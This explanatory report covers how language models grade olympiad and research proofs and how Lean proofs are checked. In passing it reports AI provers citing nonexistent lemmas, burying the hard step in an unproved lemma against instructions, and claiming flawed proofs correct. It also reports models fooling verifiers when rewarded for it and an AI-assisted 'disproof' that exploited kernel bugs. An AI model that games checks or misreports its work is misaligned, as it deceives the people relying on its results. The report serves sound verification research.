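Ospanov and colleagues report that MABGrader's relative gain in QWK over ProofGrader averages 26.4% across four models. The best model gained nothing, and MABGrader brought the weaker ones closer to it without raising the highest score. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

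### Why cheap graders can match expensive ones

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports a more favourable result on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. The graders received a reference solution and a general description of the marks 0, 1, 6 and 7, but no marking scheme for the individual problem. A mark of 6 or 7 counted as a pass.

| Grader | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cost for 200 proofs |
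|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Fails every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B have downloadable weights and are cheap to run. A statistical test showed that the first two were at most five percentage points worse than either expensive model, but not that they were better. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash led on all 1,000 proofs with 87.3%. The order changed again on ProofBench, where Gemma-4-31B did best and DeepSeek-V4-Flash worst of the three cheap models.

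These results are compatible with the low QWKs that Ospanov and colleagues found on Trojan-Bench(H), because Grayzel compared models with one another, while Ospanov and colleagues compared them with experts. Cheap and expensive models can grade equally well and still grade worse than experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model that appears in both studies, had the highest QWK for single judgements on Trojan-Bench(H), ahead of the more expensive GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

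Deciding whether a proof passes is also easier than giving it the right mark. Suppose four proofs deserve 7, 4, 2 and 0. A grader that gives them 6, 0, 0 and 0 makes the right pass-or-fail decision every time, but its marks are off by an average of 1.75 points. The expensive models did agree slightly better with the experts on how to rank the 200 proofs. This advantage may be an accident of the sample, because the cheap models' ranking scores were higher on the full set, where Grayzel did not run the expensive ones.

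Proofs with middling marks are hard to judge even as pass or fail. In 32 of the 45 cases where GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B all passed a proof that the experts had failed, the experts had given it a 4 or 5. The models could not give those marks and had to choose between 1 and 6. Grayzel also asked GPT-5.5 to judge 40 proofs on which the three models and the experts disagreed, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the models on 18. Its decisions often depended on a question of standards, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

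A reference solution probably reduces the need for a stronger model. Grayzel cites a study in which cheap graders without a reference were about 10% less accurate than expensive ones, and limits the paper's own finding to olympiad proofs that come with a reference. More reasoning helped only some models. It raised GPT-OSS-120B's agreement from 72% to 84% on a separate sample, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.0% whether it reasoned briefly or about four times as long.

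### Research proofs

Proofs of new results have no marking scheme. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on problems that researchers have solved but not yet published. The first round had no formal grading rules, so human experts had to assess the answers (*First Proof*, 2026). For the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues adopted a procedure close to that of a mathematical journal (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

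Four systems attempted ten problems in May and June 2026 and produced 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with those of animals and recruited 30 specialists, three for each problem. Two or three of them refereed each solution and recommended one of four verdicts:

- **Essentially flawless:** any objections concern style.
- **Minor revisions:** a few errors that are easy to correct.
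- **Major revisions:** a flaw that would take significant work to repair.
- **Reject:** the strategy has no clear prospect of being rescued.

An editorial board then settled on a single verdict. The boundary between minor and major revisions mattered most, because it separated passing from failing. Referees classed an error as minor if they would trust another mathematician in the field to correct it, without needing to see the correction themselves. They therefore had to know the field well enough to judge how hard an error was to fix, rather than deduct fixed marks as they would under a marking scheme.

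Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. Because some verdicts were borderline, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system six or seven correct solutions. The system's developers count six in *ProofCouncil* (2026).

Graders using a marking scheme based on the human solution would have misjudged some of this work. One problem concerned a weighted sum of random variables that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, with weights that add up to 1. The task was to find the values of p for which the sum is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' main idea was to connect the question to a known conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. One system missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for a new family of values, and found counterexamples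 for most larger p. All three referees recommended minor revisions, but the solution would have failed under a scheme that gave most of its points for the contributors' idea.

Referees also had to check the papers that a proof cited. Another solution to the same problem rested on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers. The referees could not find either result in those papers and constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas, so all three recommended rejection. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often wrote out routine parts in great detail but passed over the hardest steps, sometimes citing "standard arguments". Such proofs would easily mislead a grader that gives credit for thoroughness.

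The referees also reported on originality and attribution, but the verdict depended mainly on correctness. The organisers ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof must receive a verdict of minor revisions or better, however poor its citations. One solution passed even though parts of it followed a published paper by the problem's contributor almost line by line without citing it. The editors noted that a journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission for this.

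Such grading takes a lot of expert time. The 30 referees met at Harvard for two days, which comes to about a day and a half per solution. Barkallah and colleagues used the referees' reports to test automatic graders, and the 16 research proofs mentioned earlier come from this round. They let the graders search the web but had to block the First Proof site so that the graders couldn't look up the referees' findings. Only 3 of the 16 proofs were free of errors, so a grader that rejected everything would have been right 81% of the time.

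The third round tested five systems on ten new problems, and its results appeared on 14 October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that this round's evaluation also takes into account the effort of reading an incorrect proof. Because both the problems and the grading rules changed, a change in the pass rate from the second round would not by itself show that the systems had improved or got worse.

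## Reducing the number of wrong proofs a grader accepts

A grader that judges nine proofs in ten correctly can still be a poor guide to which proofs are correct if most of the proofs it is given are wrong. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that the best models judge more than 90% of the proofs in ProofBench correctly. They also asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by the weaker GPT-OSS-120B, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USAMO (numbers 5 and 6). All 48 proofs were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, so it judged 41, or 85.4%, correctly (the paper prints 87.2%). Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed this.

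Accepting seven of the 48 wrong proofs is a false acceptance rate of 14.6%, although with so few proofs the true rate could be between about 7% and 27%. Some of the 48 came from procedures that pick the most convincing of many attempts, so their errors may be harder to spot than those in ordinary wrong proofs.

### What an acceptance is worth

All 48 proofs were wrong, so the test doesn't show how many correct proofs GPT-5 would accept. Suppose it accepts 90% of them. If a share s of the candidates is correct, then the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

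s × 0.90/(s × 0.90 + (1 − s) × 0.146).

For 1,000 candidates this gives:

| Candidates that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 810 | 15 | 98% |
| 50% | 450 | 73 | 86% |
| 10% | 90 | 131 | 41% |
| 2% | 18 | 143 | 11% |

The grader is the same in every row. When only 2% of candidates are correct, accepting every correct proof would raise the share of accepted proofs that are correct from 11% to just 12%. To raise that share to 90%, the grader would have to accept no more than about one in every 490 wrong proofs.

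Generating more candidates makes the grader more likely to accept a wrong proof. If a model writes 16 proofs, all wrong, and the grader accepts each with probability 14.6%, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. A developer who keeps generating proofs until one passes will therefore almost always end up with an accepted proof, whether or not the model can solve the problem.

### Stricter instructions

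The easiest remedy is to tell the grader to be stricter. Mahdavi and colleagues tried three prompts on Qwen3-30B-A3B, taking the majority of five judgements. They tested the model on 204 proofs from 2025 contests and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of those solutions had the right final answer, so if the grader guessed, about 50% of the solutions it accepted would be right. They also trained the model on about 3,000 expert-marked proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the experts'.

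| Grader | Accepted proofs that are correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 18% | 99.9% | 58% | 75% |
| Open Proof Corpus prompt | 23% | 99.96% | 60% | 67% |
| Strict olympiad prompt | 58% | 87% | 65% | 16% |
| Open Proof Corpus prompt, after training | 54% | 95% | 63% | 17% |

On the contest proofs, the strict prompt looks like a good tradeoff. The figures imply that it accepted about a seventh as many wrong proofs as the general prompt but rejected 13% of the correct ones.

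The last two columns are less encouraging. With the strict prompt, the grader rejected 84% of the solutions with right answers, yet 35% of those it accepted had wrong answers. Some of the rejections may be fair, because a right answer can rest on bad reasoning, but accepting a solution with a wrong answer is always a mistake. Training had almost the same effect as the strict prompt. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise badly presented proofs, such as those with missing justifications, without getting better at the mathematics.

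Ospanov and colleagues found something similar when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on proofs with planted errors. When the model had a reference solution and a marking scheme, its marks were 3.23 points too high on average before training and 0.27 points too high after. Its quadratic weighted kappa rose only from 0.02 to 0.35, so it still often misjudged which proofs were better.

### Letting one objection reject a proof

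Another remedy is to judge each proof several times and reject it if any judgement finds an error. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call this pessimistic verification. If the passes were independent, a wrong proof would survive n of them with probability 0.146ⁿ and a correct one with probability 0.90ⁿ:

| Passes | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are correct, if 2% of candidates are |
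|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 14.6% | 11% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.1% | 44% |
| 3 | 73% | 0.3% | 83% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.007% | 99% |

Real passes are far from independent, because the same model reads the same proof each time. If GPT-5's mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have accepted only 2.5% of the wrong proofs, or about one of the 48. The vote didn't help, so GPT-5 must have repeatedly accepted the same wrong proofs. Repeated mistakes also limit a veto. If one wrong proof in ten gets past the grader on every pass, the false acceptance rate can't fall below 10%, however many passes the developer runs.

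The dependence between passes also has a benefit, because a correct proof that passes once will probably pass again. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5 mini accepted 92.3% of the correct proofs in a single pass. If passes were independent, only 38% of the correct proofs would pass twelve times in a row. Huang and colleagues report a balanced F1 of 0.87 for twelve passes, so the grader must still have accepted at least 77% of the correct proofs.

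Reading the whole proof twelve times takes a lot of compute, so Huang and colleagues also tried a progressive method. It checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first round that finds an error. For the halves and quarters, the grader still gets the full proof but must focus on one part. With three rounds, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

| Method | GPT-5 mini, balanced F1 | Cost per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B, balanced F1 | Cost per proof |
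|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.78 | $0.0060 | 0.52 | $0.0013 |
| Twelve passes over the whole proof | 0.87 | $0.0714 | 0.77 | $0.0175 |
| Progressive, three rounds | 0.85 | $0.0143 | 0.79 | $0.0049 |

The progressive method saves money mainly on wrong proofs, which it can reject early. A correct proof has to go through every round, so the savings shrink as more of the candidates are correct.

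For GPT-5 mini, the progressive method cut the false acceptance rate from about 32% to 16%, while the share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. If half the candidates are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct rises from 74% to 84%. If only 2% are correct, the share rises from 5% to 10%. A search on very hard problems, where few candidates are correct, therefore needs a much lower false acceptance rate.

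Dividing a proof too finely can also make grading less accurate. Mahdavi and colleagues had a model split proofs into single steps and accepted a proof only if every step passed. Accepted proofs were more often correct, but so many correct proofs were rejected that overall accuracy fell. This is expected, because if a grader wrongly objects to 3% of correct steps, independently, a correct proof with 20 steps has only a 54% chance of passing. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk with prompts that tell the grader to overlook slips that are easy to fix.

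### Rejections that were right after all

The cost in correct proofs may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the "correct" proofs are wrong. Huang and colleagues examined proofs that IMO-GradingBench labels as correct and the progressive method rejected, and sorted them by whether the grader's objection held up:

| Grader | Critical error | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
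| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If the GPT-5 mini sample is typical, half of its rejections were justified, and it accepted about 92% of the correct proofs, not 85.7%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's rejections were of correct proofs. A veto therefore suits a grader whose objections are usually sound.

However, the review could only make the method look better, because Huang and colleagues looked for labelling errors only among the rejected proofs. They would have missed any proof that both the experts and the grader wrongly accepted. They also knew what the grader had objected to, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

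Huang and colleagues then used the method to improve proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview attempted the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), revising its work whenever the grader reported a problem. It scored 13 of 42 points without any checking, 17 with twelve whole-proof passes and 22 with a four-round progressive check. The progressive version used almost eight times as many tokens as the unchecked attempt. Nearly all of the gain came from two problems, and the score on another fell from 6 to 4. Each method was run only once, so that drop could be due to chance. In a separate test, however, they did see needless revision spoil correct solutions, so a false rejection can make a proof worse as well as delay it.

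### Choosing a proof before judging it

A developer can also raise the share of correct proofs before the final judgement. Mahdavi and colleagues first use a knockout tournament, in which a model compares proofs in pairs, to reduce 256 candidates to 16. The model then judges each remaining proof 32 times, and they select the one with the highest average score. This takes 240 comparisons and 512 judgements, compared with 8,192 judgements if the model judged all 256 proofs 32 times. In their tests, judging each proof more than 32 times brought no improvement.

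On Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which GPT-OSS-120B can barely solve, the combined method chose a correct proof half the time, while the tournament-only baseline never did. This result comes from one problem, and Mahdavi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

If selection raised the share of correct candidates from 2% to 50%, the table above suggests that a proof accepted by GPT-5 would have an 86% chance of being correct, instead of 11%. The 86% is too high, because a model has already judged any wrong proof that wins selection favorably many times, so another model is more likely than average to accept it. Selection also returns a proof even when every candidate is wrong. In the ProofBench selection test, 15 of the 29 problems had no correct proof among their 16 candidates.

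Earlier studies disagreed on whether it is better to judge proofs separately or compare them in pairs. Mahdavi and colleagues also compared the two methods, using 32 judgements per proof and eight repetitions, and found neither consistently better. Scoring proofs from 0 to 7 was better than a yes-or-no verdict for finding the better incomplete proofs, but not consistently better for finding correct ones.

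### Training a second model to check the criticisms

A veto works only if the objections are real, and training a grader to match experts' scores doesn't specifically reward real objections. The grader can correctly give a flawed proof a low score but cite a flaw that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the grader's criticisms. The method has five stages.

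First, they collected 17,503 olympiad-style proof problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

Second, they trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof without a reference solution. If the verifier gives a score of s′ and the experts gave s, the reward is 1 − |s′ − s|.

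Third, experts scored the verifier's criticisms, and the meta-verifier was trained on these scores to judge whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier was then trained further, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's assessment, so a correct score with an invented fault earned little or nothing.

Fourth, they trained a prover to write a proof and then assess it. Before this training, the prover tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. The new reward is

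0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover accurately describes its flaws and 0 if the prover claims it is perfect.

Fifth, they used the verifier and meta-verifier to label new proofs, which became training data for the next verifier. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether each criticism is valid. If enough of the criticisms that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no real fault is found, it gets 1. They send unclear cases to experts or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

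The meta-verifier raised the average quality of the verifier's criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, which made the explanations more trustworthy. At this stage, though, the verifier's scores became no more accurate, and it caught no more wrong proofs. The 0.96 is the meta-verifier's own rating, so part of the gain may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier rates highly.

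For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. The model revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks. This rule is so strict that a correct proof would pass only 53% of the time if each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly objecting to it. Revision makes the rule workable because the model can fill in whatever detail drew an objection and try again.

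Experts then marked the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, four of six at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 on the 2024 Putnam, where its 118 points out of 120 beat the best human score of 90. All 20 solutions had passed all 64 checks. On the four remaining problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. That is a good sign, but four problems are too few to estimate how often it accepts a wrong proof.

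### Graders that mark too high

Many graders err mostly in one direction, and repeating the judgement doesn't correct that. Ospanov and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro both a reference solution and a marking scheme, and its marks were on average 1.35 points too high when it judged each proof once and 1.38 too high when they took the majority of 16 judgements. Their MABGrader, which makes the model argue for every possible mark, cut the error to 0.34 points. But it overcorrected Qwen3.5-27B, whose marks went from 1.73 points too high to 0.98 too low.

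*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared models' marks for proofs with experts' marks on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. Seven models then marked the same proofs using rubrics that the experts had refined. Four of these seven models were clearly too generous, by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick.

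Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Maverick passed every proof the experts passed, the other proofs it passed made up 22.5% of the total. The experts failed 32.3%, so its false acceptance rate was at least about 70%. The prompt may have contributed, because it told graders to return only a score, and a model that doesn't reason before answering then can't work through the proof first. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore show how badly a careless setup can perform, and the best graders of 2026 would probably do better.

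A panel of different models may avoid some of the errors that one model repeats. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the paper on the evaluation platform MathArena, used such a panel for the 2026 USAMO. Gemini 3.1 Pro first rewrote every proof in a standard format, so that style would not sway the judges. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked each rewritten proof, using a marking scheme and running code if needed. If their marks were not close, each judge saw all three assessments and marked the proof again. The lowest mark from the last round counted. People then reviewed every solution.

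The final scores were 98.2% for GPT-5.5, 95.2% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 51.2% for Kimi K2.6, 47.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.6% for Step 3.5 Flash. For the three models that also served as judges, the table gives the reviewed score and how many percentage points the jury and each judge alone were above or below it:

| Author of the proofs | After human review | Jury | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
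|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | −0.6 | +11.3 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | −0.6 | +19.1 | +11.9 | 0 |

Gemini and Claude both marked their own proofs more than 11 percentage points too high, but general leniency explains this better than self-preference. Gemini marked Claude's proofs 19 points too high, partly because those proofs had lost more marks that it could restore. It restored 36% of the marks Claude's proofs had lost and 44% of those its own had lost, so it may also slightly favour its own work. Claude restored about 22% in both cases.

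The jury's scores were almost the same as the reviewed ones, but so were GPT-5.4's alone, so the table doesn't show that three judges are better than the best one. The agreement with people may also overstate the jury's accuracy, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every fault. Taking the lowest mark corrects for generous judges, but it would make marks too low if the judges were right on average.

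### Better provers and the same grader

The jury table also shows that a grader can seem to improve just because the proofs it grades are better. The total Gemini gave Claude's proofs was 19 percentage points too high, while its total for GPT-5.4's proofs, which had hardly any faults to miss, was exactly right. Likewise, if a grader has the rates assumed for GPT-5, 86% of the proofs it accepts are correct when half the candidates are correct, and 98% are correct when 90% of the candidates are.

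Better provers also make mistakes that are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found for final answers, but this offsets only part of the gain. If nine in ten candidate proofs were correct, 94% of accepted proofs would be correct even if the false acceptance rate rose from 14.6% to 50%.

The gain disappears on problems that the prover rarely solves, which are often the ones where people most want a reliable grader. If 3 in 16 candidate proofs were correct, as among the research proofs that Barkallah and colleagues used, about 59% of the proofs accepted at GPT-5's assumed rates would be correct.

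## Checking a proof in Lean

When a proof is written in Lean's formal language, a program can check every inference by rule, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. A fluent but flawed proof, like the seven that GPT-5 accepted out of 48, has no advantage here. But the author must leave nothing out of the proof, and the checking program must have no serious bugs.

### A formal proof of x + 1/x ≥ 2

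Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Here is one for the inequality from the start of this report:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem add_reciprocal (x : ℝ) (hx : 0 < x) : x + 1 / x ≥ 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by positivity
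  have h2 : x + 1 / x - 2 = (x - 1) ^ 2 / x := by
    field_simp
    ring
  linarith
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The next names and states the theorem: if x is a real number and x is positive (assumption hx), then x + 1/x ≥ 2. Everything after ":= by" is the proof. Step h1 proves that (x − 1)²/x is never negative, step h2 shows that this fraction equals x + 1/x − 2, and the last line combines the two.

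"positivity", "field_simp", "ring" and "linarith" are tactics, small programs that search for the details of an argument. Together they produce one long expression built from axioms, definitions and theorems in the library. In Lean every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. For example, Mathlib has a theorem called sq_nonneg, and "sq_nonneg a" is an expression whose type is the statement that a² is not negative. Lean's kernel works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the theorem's statement. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid step, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the tactics or whoever wrote the proof.

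Without the assumption hx, the statement would be false, since x = −1 gives −2. Lean would report an error at h1 because the tactic could not establish the sign of the denominator.

The proof is short because it uses results already in Mathlib. Hales estimates that the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors. In fields that Mathlib covers poorly, whoever writes the proof has to formalize the missing theory first.

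### Checking a proof that an AI wrote

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a guide in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. As a precaution, it treats every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. In December 2026, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner had yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But models have learned to fool other verifiers when training rewarded them for it, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments on final answers.

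The mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the accepted axioms?
4. Does a second kernel agree?

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports how a website checked its own work, including the 26 Lean files cited on its pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

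The check begins with a separate file that contains the definitions and the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. The AI may fill in the proof but not alter the statement, since it could then prove something easier. A person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. For example, the theorem above shows that x + 1/x is never below 2, but not that it ever equals 2, so it covers only part of the problem.

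The next step is to compile the AI's file and look for any remaining "sorry". Lean accepts a file that contains one, with only a warning, so a file can compile with part of the proof missing. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, examined their system's best failed attempts at open problems. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even when the prompt forbade this. In other attempts it left a lemma unproved, describing it as a known result, but the researchers found that no such result existed.

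The next step is to run the command "#print axioms add_reciprocal", which lists every axiom that the proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. A hidden "sorry" or any axiom that the author has added appears as an extra entry. Without this check, an AI could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The list can also change for harmless reasons. *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that uses two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release finds a different proof of a routine fact.

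A Lean file can also contain programs that run while Lean compiles it, and a malicious program could interfere with a kernel running in the same process. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guards against this. It takes the trusted statement file and the AI's file, builds the proof in a sandbox, and exports the result. It then checks that the two files state the same theorem with the same definitions and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The kernel checks the exported proof in a separate process. The official guide recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious.

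The last step is to run an independent checker on the exported proof. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, Rust. A false theorem would then pass only if both Lean and the checker had bugs that let the same proof through.

### The kernel bugs of July 2026

Lean could accept a false theorem if its logic is contradictory or its kernel has a programming mistake. Hales cites a 1997 result in which Benjamin Werner translated a close relative of Lean's logic into ordinary set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that logic would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory. The failures of 2026 were programming mistakes.

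Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the release note, *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug let a hostile program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

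The second bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no "sorry". The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

The disproof was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean and leads its development, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers had a fix one hour later.

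The release note for the fix, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), acknowledges that using Comparator would not have helped. Comparator can isolate the kernel from a hostile program, but it can't correct an error in the kernel itself. Only a program that bypassed the part of Lean that processes users' code could exploit the bug, because that part catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel.

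An up-to-date version of the independent checker, nanoda, would also have rejected the disproof. Nanoda made the check that the kernel omitted, but the older version had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before the kernel bug was reported. The disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these definitions copied the kernel's design. A second checker therefore adds less protection if its design closely follows the first's.

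In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had passed. He compared such checkers to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to search the kernel for further mistakes, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught every one the search found. These were deliberate tests, so Paulson could still be right about real proofs, but they show that a second checker can catch mistakes that the kernel misses.

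### Proving that a checker is sound

Fixing individual bugs doesn't show that none remain, so Lean's developers began to use kernels that come with a proof of soundness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes the first, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, where no contradiction can be true. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

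The guarantee assumes that the set theory is consistent. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, so a kernel bug could undermine the guarantee if the proof relied on that bug. The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way for both checkers to accept an invalid proof.

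Since October 2026, the command "lake check" has rechecked a project with the official kernel inside a sandbox. Its "paranoid" option adds the checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. If the checkers disagree, at least one of them has a bug.

### The difficulty moves to writing the proof

A mechanical verdict makes it safe to generate a huge number of attempts, since a flawed attempt will almost never get through. The difficulty then lies in finding one that passes. Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how hard this was in the first half of 2026, using two collections of open problems:

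| Source of the problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions posed by Paul Erdős and collaborators | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about sequences in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |

Experts confirmed that the Lean statements of the nine solved Erdős problems matched the original questions. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Another concerns sums of two numbers, one that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and one that uses only those digits in base 4. The system proved that these sums have lower density zero, which means roughly that at some scales they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

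The system works in a loop: Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts a proof, Lean compiles it, and Gemini uses the error messages to revise it. If gaps remain when time runs out, Gemini adds a note on what the attempt showed and starts again from there. The full version also calls AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems in Lean, to fill particular gaps.

Lean rejects all failed attempts, so its verdict is little help in choosing between them. The full version therefore has a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compare unfinished proofs and rank them by how promising they look. These rankings guide the search. A bad ranking can waste effort, but it can't make a wrong proof count as a success.

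Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. A basic version, with neither AlphaProof nor the ranking, later solved the same nine problems. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of them but generally about twice as expensive on the others. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two only on problems the full version had already solved, so the comparison can't show whether the basic version would have solved any of the other 344. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic version with smaller models solved any of the nine, so the loop still needs a strong model.

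The figure of a few hundred dollars leaves out the failed attempts. A better measure is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of solutions. If each of the 353 attempts had cost a hypothetical $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine solutions. The real figure could well be higher, because a failed search ran until it reached the system's limit. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable took a significant amount of computing.

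Translating an existing proof into Lean also takes a lot of work, though it should be easier than finding a proof. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in June. It needed 8,513 lines of Lean for the first paper and 18,580 for the second. The commercial agent Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

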